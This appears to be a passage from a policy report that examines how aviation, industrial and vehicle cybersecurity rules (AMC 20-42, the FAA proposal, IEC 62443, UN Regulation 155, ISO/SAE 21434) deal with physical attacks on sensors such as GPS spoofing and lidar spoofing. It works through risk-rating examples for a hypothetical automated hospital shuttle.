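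The manufacturer then has to verify that the protection works, through analysis, inspections, reviews and robustness tests. Where necessary, it also has to test the system from an attacker's perspective. After the aircraft enters service, the manufacturer should assess threats it did not foresee.

This is strong coverage for malware. AMC 20-42 calls for countermeasures and evidence that they work, although it does not specify which attack to test them against. The process probably never starts for jamming. AMC 20-42 applies to "any" potential IUEI, but its terminology follows a EUROCAE glossary, ER 013. EUROCAE and RTCA develop their security documents as equivalents, so the exclusion in RTCA's glossary presumably applies in Europe too. If so, a jammer is not an attack path in step 3, and nobody assesses its consequences in step 4.

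The United States has moved more slowly toward similar rules. Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has dealt with cybersecurity through special conditions, which are rules written for one aircraft design when the general rules are inadequate. It issued 68 of them for cybersecurity between 2013 and 2022. In 2016, a working group that included EASA recommended a general rule. EASA adopted the group's wording in 2020, and the FAA proposed its own version in August 2024.

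The FAA's version would require manufacturers to identify and assess the security risks from "all" IUEI and to reduce them as necessary. Here "all" includes only what meets the definition of IUEI. The proposal also covers fewer types of aircraft than Europe's rules. It applies only to transport category aeroplanes, mainly airliners, and to engines and propellers, while EASA also wrote cybersecurity provisions for small aeroplanes and helicopters. The FAA considers its existing rules sufficient for those aircraft.

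The FAA had not finalized the proposal by mid-2026. *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a 1 June post on the security-regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, noted that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House for approval. The same day, the FAA published special conditions for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200. In July, GAO was still discussing what the rule would do "if finalized".

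Making the rule final would add little protection against attacks on sensors, because the FAA intends it to keep the substance of the special conditions. GAO concluded that the special conditions and the proposed rule together match the main federal and industry practices for reducing cybersecurity risk. But GAO drew those practices partly from RTCA's standards, so it was unlikely to notice the omission of an attack that RTCA's definitions exclude.

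For drones, the FAA has proposed a separate rule, Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. It is also not final. On 3 December 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House had been reviewing it since 10 July. The legal deadline is 7 December. Some of the security detail will come from model security programmes for these flights. In September, the TSA was planning closed sessions where industry representatives would help shape those programmes (Ryan, 2026, *TSA Plans Closed-Door BVLOS Security Sessions*). Until the rule and the programmes are complete, it is unclear which sensor attacks drone companies will have to address.

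Part 108 could also cause one aircraft's navigation errors to affect others. Ryan explains that under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. A drone would therefore rely on broadcasts to know which aircraft to avoid. Aircraft usually get the position they broadcast from satellite navigation. If an attacker spoofs an aircraft's receiver, the aircraft may broadcast a correctly formatted message with the wrong position, and the drone would try to avoid an aircraft that is somewhere else.

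### Does GPS spoofing count?

Parts of the FAA proposal suggest that it covers attacks on sensors. Its list of sources of cybersecurity vulnerability includes maintenance laptops, USB devices, wireless aircraft sensors, and digital data from GPS and its augmentation systems, which broadcast corrections to make GPS more accurate. The definition covers unauthorised modification of information, which fairly describes what a spoofer does to a position. It also covers the effects of external systems, which could include a hostile transmitter, although the FAA may have been thinking of the airline and airport networks that connect to an aircraft.

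The word "digital" complicates this reading. A receiver gets a digital message from each satellite that describes the satellite's orbit and clock. It also measures the signal's arrival time to work out the distance to the satellite, much as a lidar works out distance from an echo.

Delaying one satellite's signal by a microsecond adds 300 metres to the measured distance without changing the message. An attacker could also receive all the satellites' signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another. The data would be genuine, but the receiver would calculate the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own. A manufacturer could reasonably decide that the FAA's list covers forged messages but not rebroadcast ones.

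The FAA's wording may cover only part of some attacks. An attacker may first jam a receiver so that it loses the real satellites' signals, then supply false ones for it to lock on to. The manufacturer may have to consider the false signals but not the jamming.

Official usage does not settle whether jamming and spoofing count as cyberattacks. GAO's July audit repeats the exclusion of jamming in a footnote, but elsewhere lists jammed radio signals and spoofed GPS positions among the possible results of aviation cybersecurity incidents. The audit also states that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that operate an aircraft. In November, GAO described two incidents as cyberattacks: the Dallas spoofing, and jamming at Denver in 2022 that made aircraft navigation less accurate and affected onboard safety systems. That description is consistent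 with the audit's statement about avionics only if disturbing an aircraft's receiver from outside is not a cyberattack on its avionics.

The word "spoofing" also has more than one meaning. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), a second audit with the same main title, applies it to forged text messages as well, such as a false cancellation of a pilot's clearance. Authentication would stop these network attacks, but it would not necessarily expose a rebroadcast GPS signal, because the data in that signal came from the satellites.

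The FAA's text supports including GPS spoofing more than excluding it, at least when the attacker forges the data. But a manufacturer that left spoofing out could cite the footnote, and the FAA would then have to argue about the meaning of "such as".

### How aviation deals with satellite interference

There is a reasonable case for leaving jamming out of aircraft cybersecurity rules, because securing an aircraft's networks does not stop a transmitter on the ground from interfering with its receivers. A jammed receiver also usually indicates that it has lost its position, so the crew can treat the jamming like an equipment failure and navigate by other means. The case for leaving out spoofing is weaker, because a false position can look normal. The case for leaving out jamming is still incomplete, because the Denver incident affected safety systems as well as navigation.

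The scale of the problem also makes it hard to dismiss as a rare failure. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites two figures:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month.
- A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month.

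The second figure is 24 times the monthly average of the first, but they measure different things. One transmitter can affect every flight that passes, and an estimate may include flights whose crews reported nothing. Neither figure measures how often interference put an aircraft in danger. GAO says attacks are increasing in the Middle East, Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and the Baltic region.

EASA deals with the problem mainly through a safety bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026). It issued the first version in March 2022 and the fourth revision on 3 July 2026. EASA's web page on the subject lists its audience as national authorities, air traffic services, aircraft operators and manufacturers. The fourth revision includes standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference and covers electronic flight bags, the tablets and similar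 devices that crews use in the cockpit. According to EASA (2026), the revision draws on recent incidents and on the work of a joint task force with EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation.

The bulletin therefore names both jamming and spoofing, which AMC 20-42 does not, but its recommendations are not mandatory. A manufacturer that ignored malware, by contrast, would have trouble getting its aircraft certified.

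European law on incident reporting is binding and uses a much broader definition. As EASA summarises it, an "occurrence" is any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if left uncorrected. The definition does not depend on whether the event was deliberate or had an electronic cause. A serious case of jamming is therefore a reportable occurrence even though it is not an IUEI. Under AMC 20-42, manufacturers should also consider whether a reported occurrence resulted from an IUEI, so a manufacturer could investigate a case of jamming and conclude that it did not.

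In the United States, much of the responsibility falls on the FAA as the operator of air traffic control. In its September audit, GAO found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks and possible countermeasures. The FAA also had no defined system for detecting all such threats in real time. FAA officials told GAO that limited budgets were a key obstacle, and for now the agency can investigate interference only after someone reports it. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, which concern how the FAA manages these risks, works with others and protects communications. They would not change the definition of IUEI.

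### Sensors at the bottom of the factory

Industrial engineers often use the Purdue Reference Model to divide a plant's control equipment into levels. Process sensors and actuators, such as a pressure gauge and the motor that turns a valve, are at Level 0. Above them are the controllers, and then the computers that operators use to supervise the process. If a pressure sensor is wrong, every higher level uses the wrong pressure, and so does any machine learning model that looks for faults.

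The main security standards for this equipment are the IEC 62443 series, which a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA) develops. One part, IEC 62443-4-2, sets technical requirements for individual components. They fall into seven groups:

- identifying and authenticating users, devices and software
- controlling what each of them may do
- protecting the integrity of software and data
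- keeping data confidential
- restricting the flow of data
- recording security events and responding to them
- keeping the component available, for example during a flood of network traffic.

These requirements are sensible for a small computer on a network, but many Level 0 devices have too little computing power to meet them. Joe Weiss, a control-systems consultant, has made this criticism for years. In a column for Control Global, *What does the lack of cybersecurity in Level 0 devices mean to cybersecurity regulations?* (2025), he recalls starting an ISA task group in late 2017 to examine older field devices, with many of the major suppliers as members. He says the suppliers acknowledged that older Level 0 devices could not meet IEC 62443-4-2 and would need compensating controls, meaning protection from something other than the device itself.

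Newer equipment may not be much better. Weiss also describes a study by a second ISA group, which works on process safety. The group found that a modern digital pressure transmitter, of the kind that safety systems use, could not meet most of the requirements. Weiss is the source for both the task group's work and this study, and he is an advocate in this dispute. However, the suppliers' reported admission is more credible because it went against their commercial interest.

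Weiss argues that regulations and standards wrongly assume that sensor signals are uncompromised, authenticated and accurate. He says the cybersecurity rules for the North American electricity grid effectively exclude Level 0 devices. He adds that IEC 62443 and the US government's guide to industrial security, NIST SP 800-82, offer guidance for Level 2 but no adequate compensating controls for older Level 0 devices.

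Unlike the aviation definition, the US guide's definition is broad. As GAO quotes it, "operational technology" covers programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, including systems that measure it. A digital pressure transmitter is therefore within the guide's scope, but if Weiss is right about the guidance, the guide offers little help in protecting it. Dealing with attacks on sensors takes specific requirements as well as a broad definition.

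### Would compliant sensors be enough?

Much of Weiss's criticism concerns digital weaknesses. For example, he says in an interview with Lydon in *Purdue Reference Model Level 0,1 field devices cybersecurity risks* that anyone holding a technician's handheld communicator could change a sensor's identification number, and the sensor would lose contact with its controller. IEC 62443-4-2 might require the communicator to authenticate itself, which would make this much harder.

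The same requirement would not stop a physical-layer attack, because a compliant transmitter would authenticate a false pressure reading like any other. It does not protect accuracy, one of the three qualities that Weiss lists.

Meaningful security inside sensors and actuators will remain infeasible for decades in safety-critical uses, according to Sinclair Koelemij, who retired from the automation company Honeywell after 43 years on the supplier side. Replying to an earlier post by Weiss, he blamed limits on power and timing, the need for explosion protection and the difficulty of qualifying new devices for safety work. If he is right, compensating controls are the only option.

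Whether a security control is enough to deal with an attack on a sensor depends on the control. A firewall around the plant's network would not stop interference with the sensor itself. A check against the physics of the process could detect a false reading however the attacker produced it. Suppose flow sensors show 20 litres a minute entering a tank and 15 leaving. After 10 minutes, the tank should hold 50 litres more. If the level sensor shows no change, at least one of the three sensors is wrong, and the operators can investigate.

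A patient attacker could stay within the margin of error. If each flow meter is accurate to 2%, the expected change in the tank's volume is uncertain by up to 0.7 litres a minute:

0.02 × 20 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.7

The level reading could then drift by up to 42 litres an hour before this check detected a problem. A second level sensor that works on a different principle would help, since an attacker would have to falsify both readings in the same way.

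Weiss accepts that plants will have to rely on monitoring and training until secure devices are widely available. He therefore disagrees with the suppliers less about what plants should do now than about whether the standards provide for it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, may force suppliers to change. An engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices asked Weiss whether it would. Weiss believes that Level 0 devices cannot meet the Act's requirements either.

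A fence is also a compensating control, and it works better against physical-layer attacks than against hackers. Radio and sound attacks on sensors usually work only at short range, so a guarded plant can keep strangers out of range for most such attacks, but not dishonest employees. A delivery robot on a public pavement lacks this protection because strangers can get close to it.

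## The threat list in vehicle type approval

Cybersecurity rules for road vehicles start from a list of threats, whereas aviation's start from a definition of an attack. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the list in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). It includes at least one physical attack on a sensor, the use of a magnet to falsify its reading. It does not mention lidar, radar or cameras, and most of the countermeasures that could apply to sensor attacks deal with messages, networks and unauthorised access.

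The regulation applies to motorcycles, cars, buses, trucks and trailers with at least one electronic control unit. It would cover the hospital shuttle if the maker needed type approval to sell it.

### What the manufacturer has to do

An approval authority first assesses the company's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding, treating and monitoring risks, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then assesses each type of vehicle.

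Paragraph 7.3.3 requires the manufacturer to carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for a vehicle type, covering the vehicle's individual elements, their interactions with one another and their interactions with external systems. Part A of Annex 5 lists threats in a table with 67 rows of examples, which the annex describes as a baseline. The manufacturer must consider every threat in the table "as well as any other relevant risk".

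Paragraph 7.3.4 requires proportionate protection against the risks that the assessment identifies. Parts B and C of the annex pair the listed threats with mitigations, and the manufacturer must use every relevant mitigation. If a listed mitigation is "not relevant or not sufficient", the manufacturer must find an appropriate alternative. This clause is important for sensors because several listed mitigations would do nothing against a laser attack.

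Paragraph 7.3.6 requires the manufacturer to do enough testing before approval to verify that its security measures work. The authority also tests a vehicle to check a sample of the measures the manufacturer documented, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated high. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a listed threat, left an identified risk unprotected or did too little testing.

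A low risk rating weakens all the later steps. If the shuttle's maker rates the risk of lidar spoofing as low, a modest mitigation may be proportionate, and the authority is less likely to include it in its sample. If the maker adopts no mitigation, neither the maker nor the authority has one to test. The regulation specifies no attack signal and no criterion for passing, so a shuttle could be approved without anyone having tested its lidar against a spoofing attack.

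Authorities may also differ in what they expect from manufacturers. Each one sets minimum performance levels for the requirements and shares them with the others through a secure database. The others can comment, and a UN working party is supposed to settle disagreements by agreeing on a common interpretation. Until it does, one authority could require manufacturers to consider laser attacks while another does not, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

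After approval, the manufacturer must keep watching for new threats, check whether its measures still work against them and report to the authority at least once a year. The device that could aim at a lidar from 110 metres is the kind of development that should prompt such a check.

The vehicle must also supply data for analysing attempted and successful attacks, but the regulation does not specify which data. A manufacturer could therefore log network messages and leave out the raw sensor data needed to investigate a laser attack.

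### The magnet on the gearbox

All these duties concern cyber threats, a term the regulation never defines. It defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, and cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A lidar's photodetector is an electronic component, but a manufacturer could object that shining a light at it is not a cyberattack.

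Row 32.1 of the threat list weakens that objection. One of its examples is "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor", such as using a magnet on a Hall effect sensor connected to the gearbox. A Hall effect sensor produces a voltage that depends on the magnetic field around it, and it can measure a gear's speed by counting the teeth that pass. Somebody who holds a magnet against it needs no access to software or a network, and the sensor responds to the false field as it would to a real one. A lidar responds to a false laser pulse in the same way, so it is hard to explain why the magnet would be a cyber threat but the laser would not.

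A manufacturer could argue that row 32.1 does not cover laser attacks, because the heading above it, "Physical manipulation of systems can enable an attack", may suggest someone working on the vehicle by hand, as a person with a magnet would have to do. But a laser attack that fell outside the row could still be an "other relevant risk". The regulation does not define what makes a risk relevant, but researchers have hidden pedestrians from commercial lidars on a moving car. A company whose shuttle relies on lidar for emergency braking would struggle to argue that this risk is irrelevant.

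The regulation therefore probably requires the shuttle's maker to assess laser attacks, although it does not name them. It is much less clear what the maker has to do about them.

### What the mitigations would mean for the shuttle

Only two of the 67 rows contain the word "sensor". Several others could apply to attacks on sensors if read broadly.

| Row | Threat | Paired mitigation |
|---|---|---|
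| 4.1 | Forged messages, including GNSS messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| 20.3–20.5 | Tampering with monitoring, driving or diagnostic data | Access control, with a suggestion to compare data from different sources |
| 24.1 | Denial of service | Detect the attack and recover from it |
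| 27.1 | Parts designed to enable an attack, or that fail to meet criteria for stopping one | Best practice in hardware and software development |
| 32.1 | Added or replaced hardware, or manipulation of what a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

Row 32.1 of the annex's threat list covers unauthorised hardware added to the vehicle, replacement of hardware such as sensors, and manipulation of sensor information. The same row in the table of mitigations, in another part of the annex, omits both sensor examples and covers only the added hardware. The only remedy it lists is to prevent and detect unauthorised access.

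That remedy makes sense for a device spliced into the shuttle's camera cable. The maker could lock the housing and program the computer to raise an alarm if anyone disconnects the cable. Similar measures would make it harder to swap the lidar, and a cover might keep a magnet far enough from the gearbox. None of these measures would stop a laser, because its light enters through the same window as the light the lidar measures. Paragraph 7.3.4 would require the maker to find another mitigation, but row 32.1 does not list one.

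A more suitable measure appears among the mitigations for rows 20.3 to 20.5, which deal largely with falsified records and include tampering with a vehicle's mileage, speed or direction data. After requiring access control, UNECE adds that comparing several sources of information "could" reduce the risk from manipulated sensor readings or transmissions. This is the only mitigation in the annex that mentions attacks on sensors, and it is a suggestion, while most of the others use "shall".

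False speed data can cause an accident as well as a false record. A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration a needs this distance to stop:

d = v² / (2a)

Suppose the shuttle brakes at 2 m/s² to protect its standing passengers. At 20 km/h, it needs 7.7 metres to stop. If a magnet made the gearbox sensor miss every second tooth, the shuttle's computer would calculate a speed of 10 km/h and allow only 1.9 metres. Comparing the gearbox reading with the speed from satellite navigation would reveal the error.

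Comparing obstacles is harder than comparing speeds, because the maker has to decide in advance which sensor to trust and some attacks produce camera and lidar data that agree. The annex's suggestion sets no minimum standard for the comparison, so a weak one might satisfy it.

Row 16.3 appears more direct, since it names "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". It is unclear whether "short range wireless" also describes the sensors. If it does, the row covers a tyre-pressure sensor that reports by radio, and possibly a radar, but not a camera. The surrounding text supports this narrower reading because it concerns the vehicle's connectivity, including remote operation and short-range wireless communications.

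The mitigation paired with this threat would not help much under either reading. The shuttle's maker could apply security controls to the link staff use to assist the vehicle remotely. If the lidar accepts no remote commands, there is no remote access to it that the maker could secure.

The mitigation for row 24.1, denial of service, fits jamming better. UNECE's examples are a flooded internal network and a control unit that receives too many messages. A dazzled camera or a lidar flooded with laser pulses also stops providing its service. The shuttle would have to detect the attack and recover, for example by recognising the random pattern in the lidar data and slowing down until the data improved. But both UNECE examples are digital, so a manufacturer could argue that the row does not apply to light.

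Row 27.1 could in principle cover a lidar that is easy to spoof, because it includes hardware that fails to meet "design criteria to stop an attack". A lidar with a fixed scan pattern is more vulnerable than one with random pulse timing, but it fails to meet a criterion only if someone has set one. The paired mitigation is to follow best practice in development, which leaves the manufacturer or its supplier to decide whether to set such a criterion.

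### The dispute over satellite navigation

Row 4.1 is more specific than the others and lists GNSS messages among those an attacker might forge. The mitigation is mandatory: "The vehicle shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives". When manufacturers began to apply the regulation, satellite navigation systems did not yet offer the public a service for authenticating their messages.

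SAE International, co-publisher of ISO/SAE 21434, raised the issue in May 2022 at GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles. In July, it formally proposed clarifying the text of the mitigation, according to *UN R155* (2022), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Two industry associations, one for vehicle manufacturers and one for suppliers, commented, and GRVA sent the question to its cybersecurity group.

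The matter returned to GRVA in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) reproduces the session report, which summarises the positions:

- SAE's expert accepted that cryptographic authentication might be a good defence against GNSS spoofing. But the regulation should not give this example, the expert argued, until the technology was in wide use in production.
- The expert from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, confirmed that the technology was not yet deployed.
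- The UK's expert thought that there had been misunderstandings, because the regulation did not mandate any technology.
- The US expert recalled the objections that the method was unavailable, that the text mentioned no alternatives and that other technology could perform equally well.

SAE's expert agreed with the UK that the regulation did not mandate the technology, but was concerned that an example could become a requirement in practice. The expert said this had already happened to a Tier 2 supplier, a company that sells parts to a vehicle manufacturer's direct suppliers.

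The text partly supports both sides. It requires the vehicle to verify messages but does not mention cryptography, so the shuttle's maker could argue that comparing the GNSS position with the motion sensors is enough. Paragraph 7.3.4 also allows another mitigation if the listed one is not relevant or not sufficient.

However, a mitigation can be relevant and sufficient but unavailable. The regulation expressly covers mitigations that are "technically not feasible" only for older approvals. For cars, buses, trucks and trailers, these are approvals first issued before 1 July 2024 and their later extensions. For motorcycles and other light vehicles, the date is 1 July 2029. A company applying for approval of a new shuttle in 2026 could not rely on that provision, so SAE had reason to worry about how authorities would read the example.

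At the January session, GRVA rejected SAE's change in favor of a different amendment, which became Supplement 2. GlobalAutoRegs lists two changes to the examples. The first replaced an outdated name for vehicle-to-vehicle radio with "V2X", the usual term for communication between a vehicle and its surroundings. The second replaced platooning, in which vehicles travel in a close convoy, with more common uses of V2X. The amendment kept the reference to GNSS messages.

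GRVA planned to return to SAE's proposals in May 2023, according to UNECE's *Provisional agenda for the sixteenth session* (2023). In June, the UN's vehicle regulation forum voted on Supplement 2. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 35 of the 58 parties that apply the regulation were present, and all 35 voted in favour. The supplement took effect on 5 January 2024. The current text still contains the GNSS example and the same mitigation.

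SAE's objection has since weakened. In July 2025, the European satellite navigation system Galileo launched a service called OSNMA, which adds a digital signature to its navigation messages. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, an announcement from the EU's space agency (EUSPA), explains that existing signals carry the signature but receivers need new software logic to check it. With such a receiver, the shuttle could verify Galileo's messages, but its maker would still have to decide how far to trust satellites from other systems.

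EUSPA acknowledges that OSNMA makes spoofing much harder but prevents neither spoofing nor jamming. If an attacker rebroadcast genuine signals, the shuttle could verify every message, as row 4.1 requires, and still calculate the wrong position.

The Tier 2 supplier's experience suggests that naming an attack can have practical effects, even when officials say the text doesn't require a particular solution. The phrase "GNSS messages" was apparently enough to lead to a demand for authentication two steps down the supply chain. The annex has no similar phrase about lasers that a vehicle manufacturer could copy into its contract with a lidar supplier.

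### More detailed guidance and stricter tests

The US guidance contains the examples the UN list lacks. In recommendation G.6, NHTSA names lidar spoofing and camera blinding, along with the other sensor attacks described earlier. The recommendation also includes the "excitation of machine learning false positives", which means making a model detect something that is not there. NHTSA cites a published demonstration or study for each example, such as a 2019 study of Tesla's Autopilot by the Chinese company Tencent.

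NHTSA also recommends that manufacturers give priority to the safety of occupants and other road users. They should design out unreasonable risks to safety-critical systems or reduce them to an acceptable level, and remove functions that create unavoidable and unnecessary risks where possible. They should use several layers of protection against the remaining risks. NHTSA also aims for vehicles to respond safely when an attack succeeds, which is useful for sensors because no manufacturer can keep all hostile light away from a camera.

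If the shuttle's maker followed this guidance, its assessment would probably be more thorough than one based on the UN table alone. For example, it would consider altered road signs, a scene attack that none of the 67 rows describes. But the guidance is voluntary, and the United States has no type approval for road vehicles. Manufacturers there certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, so no authority would check the cybersecurity assessment before the shuttle went on sale.

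A European authority could treat NHTSA's list as evidence that lidar spoofing is a known and relevant risk, then refuse approval under the UN regulation to a manufacturer that had not considered it. The regulation does not require an authority to do this.

China's GB 44495-2024, a mandatory national standard that took effect on 1 January 2026, is more concrete about testing than the UN regulation. Both require a cybersecurity management system, and GB 44495-2024 also sets technical requirements for the vehicle and methods for testing them. The requirements fall into four groups: external connections, communications, software updates and data. The standard seems designed mainly for network attacks, since the shuttle's lidar window and camera lens do not fit easily into any of these groups. A fixed test method makes compliance easier to check, but only for the attacks the standard covers.

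### Automated driving and the 2026 proposals

Rules for automated driving would be a natural place to require protection against sensor attacks, because an automated vehicle has no driver who might notice that a sensor is wrong. The UN has developed these rules both as a regulation for countries that use UN type approval and as a global technical regulation that other countries can adopt into their own law. If the rules leave cybersecurity to Regulation 155, the same threat list applies to a driverless shuttle as to an ordinary bus.

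The UN's cybersecurity group reviewed the cybersecurity and software requirements in the global technical regulation in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). At the same meeting, the UK raised a problem concerning companies that operate automated vehicles. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but an operator is a customer, not a supplier. If a hospital operated an automated shuttle, an attacker who broke into the hospital's computers might send the shuttle unauthorised commands that appeared to come from the hospital.

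The UK proposed to deal with this by amending the threat list and the table that contains the mitigation for GNSS spoofing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) summarises the proposal as covering threats such as forged messages, injected code, viruses and denial of service through communication channels. The proposal would therefore revise the part of the annex where a reference to sensor spoofing might fit, but to address network attacks.

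Other proposals from January to May 2026 concern vehicles converted by a second company, how software versions are identified, and which authority may issue certificates. None of the summaries on GlobalAutoRegs mentions sensors.

Two of the proposals could still affect sensors indirectly. One, outlined by the UK, would allow approval of components and separate technical units as well as whole vehicles. If a lidar qualified, its maker could seek approval for it and would have to assess the risks itself. The company that knows most about the lidar's pulse timing and internal circuits would then be directly responsible for considering how an attacker might exploit them. It would still use the same threat list unless the UN changed that too.

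The other proposal, from the cybersecurity group, would exempt added equipment from further assessment if its own cybersecurity risk is negligible and it connects to the vehicle only through an approved interface. A company that converts vehicles might add a camera that connects this way. If the authority judged the camera's risk only by its data connection, it could approve the conversion without considering how a bright light would affect the picture.

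## How risk rating treats an attack through the air

UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to assess their risks, which they commonly do with the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) procedure in ISO/SAE 21434. This procedure can cover a laser attack on a lidar, but the rating depends heavily on which method the manufacturer chooses and how it interprets the word "physical". For the hospital shuttle, the feasibility of the same attack can be rated very low, low, medium or high.

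### Broad definitions and no list of attacks

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is a process standard for vehicle electronics whose development or modification began after August 2021.

The standard's definitions leave room for attacks on sensors. It defines an attack as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario" and, unlike aviation's rules, does not exclude physical attacks. It defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", so a lidar that works exactly as designed can still have one. The standard protects pedestrians and passengers as well as drivers.

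Nothing in the standard's definitions excludes attacks on sensors, so Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) go too far in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* when they describe specific attacks, such as those on sensors, as outside its scope. But they are right that the standard does not address these attacks specifically. It requires manufacturers to identify threats but, as Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues point out, does not specify a method. An analyst who has never heard of lidar spoofing could follow every step and miss it.

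### The steps of the assessment

Suppose the shuttle's maker does think of lidar spoofing. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, describe the steps of a TARA, which would run roughly as follows for the shuttle:

1. **Assets.** The maker describes the function it is analysing, here emergency braking, and lists what needs protection. An asset has properties such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. One asset is the set of distances the lidar measures.
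2. **Damage scenarios.** These are the harmful consequences for road users. The shuttle fails to brake and hits a pedestrian.
3. **Threat scenarios.** These are the possible causes of the damage. The measured distances lose their integrity, so the pedestrian disappears from the data.
4. **Impact.** The maker rates the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The safety ratings come from ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. A collision that could kill the pedestrian is severe.
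5. **Attack paths.** Somebody beside the route aims a laser at the lidar and floods it with pulses as the shuttle approaches a crossing.
6. **Attack feasibility.** The maker rates how easily an attacker could do this, from very low to high.
7. **Risk.** The maker combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5, using a table or a formula. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the most feasible one usually counts.
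8. **Treatment.** The maker avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk.

The assets the maker lists in the first step can determine whether the attack appears in the risk rating. If the maker lists only the lidar's data messages, it may conclude that authentication protects their integrity, because the laser does not alter a message after the lidar has sent it. If it lists the measured distances, the laser violates their integrity. A sticker on a road sign does not violate the integrity of the camera's messages or measurements, because the camera records the sign correctly. To include scene attacks like this one, the maker also has to list the output of perception as an asset.

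The last step determines what the maker has to do. According to Kayashima and colleagues, a decision to reduce a risk leads to a cybersecurity goal. For the shuttle, the goal might be to stop for a pedestrian even when the lidar data are false. If the maker shares or retains the risk, it instead records a cybersecurity claim, which can justify leaving the design as it is. The feasibility rating often determines whether the maker needs a goal or a claim.

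### Three ways to rate feasibility

The standard recommends basing the feasibility rating on one of three methods, according to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023). An annex gives example values for each. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) found that two of the methods give a very low feasibility rating to every attack on a vehicle's electronics that needs physical access.

The simplest method rates feasibility only by the attack vector, meaning where the attacker has to be. Network attacks are rated high, adjacent attacks medium, local attacks low and physical attacks very low.

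Another method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. It multiplies four numbers and a constant:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V, again the attack vector, is 0.85 for network, 0.62 for adjacent, 0.55 for local and 0.20 for physical. C is 0.77 for a simple attack and 0.44 for a complex one. P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no privileges on the system, and U is 0.85 if no user has to do anything. The four ratings divide the possible scores, from about 0.12 to 3.89, into roughly equal bands. A score up to 1.05 is very low, and one from about 2 to just under 3 is medium.

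With V at 0.20, the score cannot exceed 0.91, whatever the other three numbers are. The CVSS method therefore always gives a physical attack the same rating as the simpler method does.

The third method adds up points for the effort an attack takes. More points mean lower feasibility. Breier and Hou list the standard's example values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
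| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Up to 13 points is high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low and 25 or more very low.

The standard's weights are examples in informative annexes, and Breier and Hou expect some organisations to use different scales. *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) therefore overstates how binding the weights are when it says that they are fixed and prevent companies from adapting the methods to vehicles. Still, a company that uses the published values has less to explain to an auditor than one that sets its own.

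### Rating an attack on the shuttle

For the roadside laser, the attacker needs no privileges and nobody in the shuttle has to do anything. If the maker treats the attack as simple, the CVSS score depends only on the vector:

- Physical: 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91, very low
- Adjacent: 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84, medium

Aiming a laser at a moving lidar is arguably not simple. If C is therefore set to 0.44, the adjacent score falls to 1.62, which is low. The physical score falls to 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52, which is still very low.

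The points method does not use the word "physical", but requires more judgement. The values below are illustrative and based on the assumptions that the attacker can learn from public sources which lidar the shuttle carries, and that a fixed route gives easy opportunities to attack.

| Factor | First attacker | Follower who builds the device | Follower with a finished device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 | 1 |
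| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 31, very low | 18, medium | 12, high |

Small changes in the assumptions can change the rating, and so can the choice of scale. If the maker rates the window of opportunity as moderate, because the shuttle is in view for only a few seconds at a time, the total in the middle column rises to 21 and the rating drops to low. Abouelnaga and Jakobs reproduce an older scale from EVITA, a research project on vehicle security, which gives 10 points instead of 17 for up to six months. On that scale the first attacker's total would be 24, and the rating would be low instead of very low.

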